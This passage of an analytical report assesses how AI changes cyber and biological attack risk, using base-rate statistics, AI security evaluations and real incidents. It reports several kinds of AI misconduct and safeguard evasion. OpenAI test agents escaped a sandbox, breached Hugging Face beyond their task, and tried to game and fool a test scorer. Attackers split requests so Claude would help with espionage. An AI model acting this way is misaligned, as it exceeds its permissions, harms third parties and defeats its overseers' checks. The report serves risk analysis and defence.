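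Insiders need separate treatment because their skill and access are not independent. A scientist in a high-security laboratory or an engineer who works on model weights has access because of their skill. Both factors may be close to 1 for such a person, so the remaining risk depends on whether they want to do harm and whether anybody would notice in time. AI assistance adds little to their ability, so vetting, a second person in the room and colleagues who will report a worry matter more than any limits on a model's answers.

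## What past incidents cannot show

Ordinary weaknesses account for most of the breaches, thefts and sham purchases described so far, but this doesn't show that novel capabilities matter little. Attackers choose how they get in, and a record of the routes they chose contains little information about the ones they passed over.

### Cheap routes hide expensive ones

Suppose an attacker can get into a company by an ordinary route that costs $10 or a novel one that costs $100, and that success is worth $200. The ordinary route yields a profit of $190 and the novel one $100, so the attacker always chooses the ordinary one. An investigator who collects a thousand such attacks will find no trace of the novel route, and cannot tell from them whether it would have cost $11 or $11 million.

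| Situation | Ordinary route | Novel route | Attacker uses | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 100 | Ordinary | 10 |
| Company fixes its passwords | 150 | 100 | Novel | 100 |
| AI makes the novel route cheap, passwords unfixed | 10 | 5 | Novel | 5 |
| AI makes the novel route cheap, passwords fixed | 150 | 5 | Novel | 5 |

Fixing the company's passwords raises the cost of the ordinary route by 140, from 10 to 150. The attacker then switches to the novel route, which costs 100, so the fix raises the attacker's cost by only 90. The attack still goes ahead because the target is worth 200 to the attacker. The fix is worthwhile nonetheless, because it deters anyone who values the target at only 50. If AI then cuts the cost of the novel route to 5, the attacker will use it immediately, and no past case would have given warning.

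How a defender should spend extra money can depend on the attacker's costs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first, in discovery or in faster response, and an attacker who then decides how much effort to make. In one worked example, when a unit of effort costs the attacker 0.125, all the extra money should go into response. At 0.25 it should be split between the two, and at 4 or above the existing defences deter the attack without extra spending.

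Attackers do switch methods when defences improve. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals took cloned cards to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud on purchases made without the physical card rose much higher than the banks had forecast (Böhme and Moore, 2010). Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found a similar pattern in terrorist attacks between 1968 and 1988. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings and assassinations increased. A later review, summarised by CrimeSolutions, a US government guide to research on crime, also found that other kinds of terrorism increased after airports tightened security, with no significant change in terrorism overall.

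In both cases the attackers moved to another familiar method. A company usually has many ordinary routes in, and attackers will work through those before trying a much harder one. This is a good reason to expect ordinary attacks to continue for a long time at most organisations, but a weaker one at the best-defended organisations, which have the fewest easy routes left.

How long a cheap route lasts also depends on who is attacking. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe criminals who attack machines in bulk and pay a large fixed cost for each new exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. They keep using an old exploit until patching leaves too few victims. If N machines have the flaw and their owners patch at a rate λ, the number still open after time t is

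N × e^(−λt).

If 100,000 machines are vulnerable and 90% of those still unpatched are fixed every six months, 1,000 remain vulnerable after a year. Data on two million attack signatures supported the predictions of a model by Allodi and colleagues, including that mass attackers are slow to adopt new flaws. Earlier research they cite found that web attackers used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public catalogues. Many of the rest were probably usable, but attackers did not need them. The model deliberately excludes specialised groups that pursue a few chosen targets, such as a state that wants one particular AI model.

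Some attacks may be missing from the record for the less worrying reason that they would lose money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. AI could change that too, if it made finding the names almost free.

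### When it makes sense to wait for a failure

A defender who doesn't know which route of attack is cheapest could let attackers reveal it. Böhme and Moore use their "iterated weakest link" model to explain when this is rational. In the model, a company protects an asset against several threats, each with its own defence. The company knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows the true figures. In each round, the company decides which defences to add. The attacker then takes the cheapest route still open, if it is profitable, and the company can close that route in the next round.

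In the model's example, the asset is worth $1 million, there are 25 threats, and each successful attack costs the company $25,000. The company expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. If those estimates are exactly right, the company should build 11 defences at once, and no attacks follow. This number makes sense if attackers gain about what the company loses, since the twelfth attack would cost them $26,000 and bring in about $25,000. The results change as σ, which measures how far the true costs differ from the estimates, increases.

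| Uncertainty (σ) | Defences, if the company has only one chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start, if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At σ = 1, a company that can add defences later suffers more attacks than one that must choose them all in advance. But its return on security spending is 52.8% instead of 31.2%, because it pays for fewer defences it didn't need. At σ = 4, a company that must choose in advance gives up on defence, while one that can add defences later still starts with seven defences. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of sensible spending. They also note that the model includes only the company's own losses, so a choice that is rational for the company may be bad for the public.

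Defenders can learn without being attacked. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to investment in secure software engineering, which reduces the defender's uncertainty about its own flaws before release and makes attacks more expensive.

Waiting is bad advice when a single failure is irreversible. In the example, the company loses 2.5% of its asset in an attack and applies the lesson in the next round. If an attack destroyed everything, there would be no next round. Even a survivable loss can be too large to risk. Suppose a defence costs 1 and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will use the open route before the next round. If the loss would be 5, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5, which is less than the cost of the defence. If the loss would be 10,000, the expected loss is 1,000.

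In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that neither detection nor recovery can substitute for prevention when an AI agent might do irreversible harm. But their conclusion depends largely on the assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. That assumption is more plausible for a single automated transaction than for a theft or takeover with many steps, where an early failure can give warning of a later one. The forum members who used Mythos, for example, exposed a weak supplier while doing little damage. Defenders can learn from failures like that before an irreversible one occurs.

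### Attacks that nobody counted

Breach records leave out the breaches that nobody noticed, and they may miss a larger share of some kinds than of others. Suppose investigators detect 80% of ordinary attacks but only 10% of novel ones, and they know of 95 ordinary attacks and 5 novel ones. The true totals would be about 119 ordinary attacks (95 ÷ 0.8) and 50 novel ones (5 ÷ 0.1). Novel attacks would then be about 30% of all attacks, though only 5% of the recorded ones.

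Nobody knows the real detection rates, and the bias could run the other way. Someone who logs in with a stolen password looks like an employee. So did the North Korean remote workers, many of whom went unnoticed for months.

This correction doesn't help when the count is zero, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. It then applies the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event happens at rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n.

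Suppose that none of Verizon's 22,000 or so breaches involved a beyond-human step. The 95% upper bound on the share that do is

3 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 0.00014, or about one in 7,300.

The bound still allows three such breaches among 22,000 cases, which is about a year's worth of Verizon's cases. Three a year would be a great many if each could lead to a catastrophe. If only one in ten such breaches came to light, the bound would be 30. But the bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some unobserved side effects of a drug look more common than they are.

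The bound also applies only if future attackers resemble past ones. Verizon's data ends in October 2025, so none of the attackers in it could have used the AI models of late 2026. For attackers with those models, the relevant sample may be very small. If there were 50 known cases and none involved a beyond-human step, the bound would be 3/50, or 6%.

The absence of catastrophes is even weaker evidence. No AI system has killed a million people in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four observations are too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53 on the annual chance of such a catastrophe. Four years without one therefore can't rule out a chance as high as 53% a year, though this is no reason to believe the chance is anywhere near that high. The historical record is no help in estimating the chance of human extinction, because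 anybody who consults it must live in a world where extinction hasn't happened.

### A few very large losses

A few incidents cause most of the damage. In the database behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceeded $10 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. The mean loss was larger than at least 90% of the losses. For malicious data breaches, *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports a mean loss about 47 times the median. If 0.17% of incidents cost more than $1 billion, an analyst who studies 200 incidents has a 71% chance of seeing no loss that large, and will probably underestimate the average loss.

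Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to work out how rare the largest events are. Only four events in their data, which covers 2020 to 2024, counted as catastrophes, too few to fit a curve. They therefore searched insurance claims for smaller events that had hit more than one organisation, and found over 150. They ranked these "cyber kittens" by number of victims, as a stand-in for economic loss. The sizes were consistent with a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor, in this case between five and seven. With a factor of 6.4, an event 100 times as large as the biggest of those five years should happen about once every

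5 × 6.4 × 6.4 ≈ 205 years.

Henderson and colleagues give 206 years, and a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion.

If events ten times as large are less than ten times as rare (about six times, for example), each tenfold step up in size adds more to the expected loss than the step before it, and the average keeps growing until something limits how large an event can be. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* also finds losses too uneven to have a finite average. However, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a finite expected loss in complaints to the French Gendarmerie. People who complain to the police and companies that claim on insurance may have different kinds of loss, so both findings could be right. Neither finding justifies extending a curve from insurance claims to events that kill millions of people.

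Typical losses from breaches have grown faster than extreme ones. Pain and Romanosky (2026) report that the median annual loss rose 15-fold in 15 years, to nearly $3 million. The average loss in the top tenth rose almost fivefold between 2008 and 2024, to more than $28 million. According to Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), the chance of having an incident has more than doubled since 2008 for firms under $1 billion, but halved for those over $100 billion.

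Weighting incidents by cost doesn't necessarily make novel capabilities look more important. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents affecting several organisations. Credential attacks played a part in 25 of them, accounting for 68% of the losses. Insiders or third parties contributed to 34, accounting for 99%. State-affiliated groups were behind only one in five incidents but 58% of the losses. The costliest attacks on record thus mostly involved trusted access, often used by unusually capable people.

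### Imagined plots and claims nobody can refute

Planners can go wrong by filling these gaps in the record with whatever is easiest to imagine, and the gaps themselves are not evidence that novel capabilities are dangerous. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2005) complained that American officials were defending against particular film plots, such as anthrax from crop dusters or terrorist scuba divers, instead of the broad threat of terrorism. He calls such an "overly specific attack scenario" a movie-plot threat. Like a detailed takeover story, it feels likely because it is vivid, but a defence built around it works only if the planner has guessed the right plot. In *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian*, Schneier writes that billions spent on guarding the London Underground are wasted if terrorists bomb a school instead.

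Schneier prefers to spend money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is. After the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai, he observed that trained men had needed nothing more sophisticated than guns and grenades.

A DNA supplier that screened orders only for the parts of Yudkowsky's protein factory would be defending against a movie plot. Screening for dangerous sequences in general is a broader defence, because many plots involve ordering DNA. Schneier's advice has a limit, though, because emergency response is little use against a harm that kills the responders too. In that case, a specific defence may be worth funding even if the plot is unlikely.

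It is also a mistake to treat the lack of novel attacks as a sign that they are coming. Someone might argue that attackers are saving their best methods, or that nobody has noticed them. Either could be true, but the record would also contain no novel attacks if nobody were capable of one. Bayes' rule for updating a belief makes this precise:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(none seen, if the danger is real) ÷ P(none seen, if it is not).

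If we would almost certainly see the same evidence whether or not a claim is true, seeing it hardly changes the odds that the claim is true. So an argument that would fit any possible record of past incidents gets no support from the actual record.

Much ordinary security advice cannot be proved wrong by experience. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a break-in can prove a password insecure, but no number of years without one can prove it secure. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident. Anyone who insists that passwords must be longer can reply that the attack hasn't happened yet. New information can therefore justify adding safeguards to a list but never removing them, which leaves defenders with no systematic way to rank them.

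Herley's analysis suggests a time limit as a partial remedy, because a prediction with a deadline can turn out to be wrong. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) likewise proposes improving security claims through counterexamples, as scientists do with theories. A claim about a novel capability becomes testable if it names a system, a task and a deadline, for instance that a particular AI model will, within a month, break into a network with no known weaknesses. Such a test can also reveal ways in that real attackers have had no reason to use.

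### A checklist for correcting a base rate

1. Write down what the rate is a share of, and check whether the organisations in the sample resemble the one you are defending.
2. Separate attackers who will accept any victim from those who want this one. Use the second group even if it leaves only a handful of cases.
3. For each route missing from the record, estimate its cost to an attacker today, after you close the cheaper routes, and after the next improvement in AI.
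4. Divide each count by the share of such attacks likely to come to light. If that share is a guess, try a high value and a low one.
5. Replace every zero with an upper bound, counting only cases in which the attacker could have had the ability in question.
6. Weight the cases by harm, then repeat the calculation without the largest one. If the answer changes completely, don't rely on the average.
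7. Ask whether you could recover from the first failure. If you could not, don't wait for it to appear in the record.
8. Name an observation, with a date, that would make you lower your estimate of the danger.

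## What AI systems have done in tests and in real attacks

As predicted, an AI model broke into a network with no known weaknesses in November 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 12 attempts over four days at a simulated company network built to be secure. The model took over the network every time, without human help. This is strong evidence that AI has made it much easier to carry out some steps of an attack that used to require experts. It is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because nobody was defending the simulated network, and the AI-run attacks reported so far have mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses.

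### Unknown flaws by the thousand

In the weeks before it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of them because they were still unpatched, so outsiders could check very few at first. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in all of 2025. The two numbers measure different things, since attackers never use most flaws, but they suggest that software contained far more unknown flaws than attackers had the time or need to find. Finding each flaw takes expert skill, and what is new is how many the model found.

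A flaw does little harm until somebody writes a program that exploits it, and a break-in often needs several such programs in sequence. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. Earlier models were much worse at this.

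Outside testers also found a large improvement, but also clear limits. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which ask the solver to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

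The Last Ones was an easy target in important ways. Its builders had planted a route for the attacker to find, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site, because it got stuck in the office systems before reaching the machinery. So in April, the best available model could sometimes take over a badly defended network once it was inside. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model was the second to finish The Last Ones.

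The institute also tracks how long a task, measured by the time a human expert would need, models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the projections. The difference between the two estimates is large when compounded over a year:

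2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8-fold growth, against 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9-fold.

A defender who planned in late 2025 for attackers to become three times as capable in a year would have been too optimistic by about half.

### A network with no planted way in

The newer network, Zero Energy, imitates one at a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had put the network through threat modelling and a security review and did not intentionally leave any route open, so any way in had to be one they had missed.

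| Model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. A fault in the institute's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that the model never fails, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can try again.

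How the models got in matters more for grading than how often. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as calling this "original and experimental security research" and saying it had not seen such behaviour before. That makes these expert steps but not beyond-human ones, because skilled human testers also find unexpected ways into networks that follow the rules. Some news coverage compared the five hours of the fastest run with the five months that people spent building Zero Energy, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different jobs. To show that a step was beyond human ability, somebody would have to give skilled people the same network and see them fail.

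Several conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The lack of internet access made the task harder. The network was also smaller than most real ones, which meant less to search but fewer ways in.

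Because of the setup mistake, Zero Energy mainly tests a model's ability to spread through a network rather than to gain access to it. This makes it more relevant to ordinary weaknesses, because a contractor's login, a remote worker using a false name or a careless supplier's software can give an attacker the sort of foothold that the models had by accident. In the past, a criminal with such a foothold might have lacked the skill to get further in a well-built network. If a model can supply that skill for $168, each stray login becomes more dangerous. The next version of the range will have separate tests for starting outside the network and starting inside it.

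The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses how quickly this ability has grown since April. The institute asks readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' abilities, since better instructions or more computing time might improve their performance. But the models could achieve less against a real company, because its security staff might shut them out in the first hour.

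Results from tests on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to find zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% of each group. Neither model solved any in the top group, "Elite", so some expert steps were still difficult for AI as of the autumn. But GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for an AI, and the Elite challenges may not be far out of reach.

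### What cheap attempts are worth to an attacker

The low cost matters even if these models do much worse against real companies. Suppose that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and that each attempt costs $168. An attacker would then spend on average

100 × $168 = $16,800

for each success. Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Even at one success in a thousand attempts, the bill would be $168,000, and the attack would still pay well against a large company. The true cost would be higher, since criminals also have to hide their tracks and collect the money, but those costs existed before.

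They also need a model whose safeguards won't block their requests. OpenAI told the Guardian that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the institute tested. It reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. The forum members who used Mythos Preview through a contractor's login got past similar limits on access within a day.

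Attackers can avoid such limits by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In its own tests in 2025, the AI Security Institute found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, and it later measured a narrower gap. It warned that the narrower gap might not hold after the large jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap were six months, then in the spring of 2027 anybody could download a model able to take over Zero Energy. A company that needs a year to reorganise access to its servers would not finish by then, even if it started now.

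### Novices in a laboratory

An AI model that gives people expert help with computing does not necessarily help them as much in a laboratory, where it can advise but a person has to do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little biology experience, a set of laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

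*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study in which participants had 39 sessions. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. None of these differences was statistically significant.

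The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about 10 people in the AI group and 5 in the other would have finished, a difference that a trial of this size would usually miss. It also did not test people who already have some training, such as the members of Aum Shinrikyo, or the models of late 2026. Skill was the main limit on biological weapons before AI, and nothing in the trial suggests that this had changed by the summer of 2025.

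### Persuasion

In some takeover stories, the AI has irresistible powers of persuasion. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100. A model the researchers had optimised for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed by about 26 points. Training a model to persuade raised the effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

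Effects were smaller in a real election. In *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported on conversations between AI models and about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential vote. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points.

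Changing someone's opinion about a tax is very different from getting them to reveal a password, and paid participants have little reason to be suspicious. A smaller experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues in 2024 is closer to a real attack. They sent deceptive emails to 101 people who had agreed to take part in a study. Of those sent emails that an AI had researched and written by itself, 54% clicked on the link. The share was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary junk mail. By this measure, the AI was as persuasive as human experts and far cheaper, though almost half of the people who received its emails did not click.

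It does not have to be. If an approach works on only 5% of employees and an AI makes it to 50 of them, the chance that at least one gives in is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%,

provided that nobody warns the others. A login that needs a physical security key protects the company against a mediocre email and a brilliant one alike, because an employee cannot read the key out over the phone.

### Attacks on real organisations

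In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. The group told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm and split the job into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

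The attackers in this campaign divided the labour in a new way, but they used existing methods and relied mostly on standard, freely available tools. Claude also sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* goes too far in claiming that the campaign "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare".

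In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had also used AI for an expert step, developing a zero-day exploit with its help. One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show that the ability to find and use new flaws with AI is not confined to the laboratories that test for it.

*AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes in unusual detail how an attacker used an AI agent in the autumn of 2026 to seek credentials for a cloud service that sells access to leading AI models. The attacker created throwaway accounts at Perplexity, an AI search company, in late October. On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, or around 60 a second. It tried to trick Perplexity's servers into handing over credentials and guessed the names of more than 3,300 private files. None of this worked, and Perplexity's AI agent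 detected the activity and alerted the security team.

The agent was more persistent than most people would be. In one campaign, a single copy created 276 further tasks for itself in 19.5 hours, about one every four minutes. It marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, then returned to 19 of them in later tasks to try something new. The agent's software, Cairn, is a free tool that security testers use on their clients' systems.

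At another company, the agent persisted and found a customer's login token that still worked. Somebody had deleted the token from a piece of code, but it remained in the code's saved history. The agent used it to take control of the customer's workspace. It also stole secrets from a third company. Perplexity could warn both companies because the attacker had left more than 10,000 files on a server that anyone could browse. The token and the attacker's open server were both ordinary weaknesses. Cancelling the token when it was deleted from the code would have made it useless.

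AI systems have also entered other people's computers without a criminal directing them. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. In the most serious such case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

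| Case | How the AI or its user got in | Grade of entry | What was new | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Known techniques, standard tools | Mostly ordinary | AI did most of the work | Better control of credentials |
| Firewall campaign, early 2026 | Reused passwords | Ordinary | Number of victims for a small team | Second proof of identity |
| Criminals' zero-day, reported May 2026 | Unknown software flaw | Expert | AI helped develop the exploit | No patch could exist yet |
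| Models in security tests, summer 2026 | Mostly basic means, such as exposed credentials | Mostly ordinary | No human attacker | Reliable isolation of the test |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Suppliers' software | Ordinary or expert | AI agents found a way in within hours | Limits on what each product could reach |
| Perplexity, November 2026 | Did not get in | – | Speed and persistence | None: the checks held |
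| Perplexity attacker's other victim | Working token in old code | Ordinary | AI searched the code's history | Cancelling exposed tokens |

These cases are too varied, and some too thinly described, to yield a percentage. No entry in the table required a beyond-human step.

### Old methods made faster, or expertise made cheap

British officials favour the view that AI mainly speeds up old methods. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. It added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents are cheap and exhaustive, and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to break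 into the European Commission in October.

The other view is that AI makes once-rare methods routine. Most of the evidence comes from tests between April and November 2026: the thousands of zero-days, the takeover of Zero Energy and the results on real software. The main evidence from outside a laboratory is Google's report of the criminals' zero-day.

Verizon's and Mandiant's breach counts and the espionage campaign all predate Mythos Preview and Astra. This evidence supports the first view for 2025, but it can't settle which view is right, because the second view rests mainly on those two models.

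More recent reports have a different problem, which is that careless attackers are easier to study. The NCSC notes that today's attack agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and warns that future ones may not be. Much of what is known about the firewall campaign and the attack on Perplexity comes from files the attackers left unprotected on their own servers. An attacker skilled enough to use a new flaw quietly would probably not make that mistake. METR, which evaluates AI models, has collected 44 incidents involving AI agents. Even if none contained a beyond-human step, by the rule of three up to 3 ÷ 44, or about 7%, of similar incidents could still contain one. That estimate also assumes a random sample, which a collection of known cases is not.

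The absence of expert attacks is also less reassuring because defenders may have had a few months' start, as developers gave them the strongest models first. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of new flaws. The marked rise that the NCSC described three weeks later was in attacks with AI agents, which is a different measure.

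The two views are also less opposed than they look, because attackers without expertise can exploit flaws that expert defenders have found. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026. Each of these flaws becomes an ordinary weakness wherever nobody installs the patch, and organisations were slow to patch even before the number of patches rose. A team that can install 100 patches a month and receives 300 falls another 200 behind every month. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC expected AI's most important effect to be in finding and exploiting flaws, and thought AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lacked the latest fixes.

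The nearest candidate for a beyond-human step comes from cryptography. Geo News reports that Anthropic announced, in the same week as the Zero Energy results, that Claude models had found a new way to attack mathematical problems used in encryption. Anthropic saw no immediate threat. Human cryptographers also find new attacks of this sort, so this one counts as an expert step on the scale used here. A method that broke widely used encryption outright would be different, because no password policy or patching schedule would protect the data.

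Attacks on well-run organisations in 2027 should help show which of the two views is right. If AI mainly speeds up old methods, companies that check every request, cancel old tokens and patch within days should continue to keep attackers out, as Perplexity did. If AI has made expertise easy to get for attackers as well as testers, attackers should start breaking into these companies through previously unknown flaws.

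## A worked case: the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got in through previously unknown flaws, and nobody had ordered them to do it. OpenAI, Hugging Face and three outside researchers have published accounts with enough dated detail to grade each step and ask which ones mattered.

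The known harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models that Hugging Face's users download. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents copied four private code repositories. This harm is nowhere near any threshold for a catastrophe, so the case is mainly useful for showing how the agents got in and why nobody stopped them.

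### Why the agents left the test

In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

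No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not lead to the hidden data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents stuck on such tasks usually started looking for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and become convinced that the scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they spent the next few days trying to fool that check.

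OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers on the first day and received full marks.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to steal, while Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, so the motives overlapped. An AI model assigned these labels, and the researchers had no time to check them closely. On either account, the agents were not trying to do damage, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), likewise said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

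### Ten weeks, step by step

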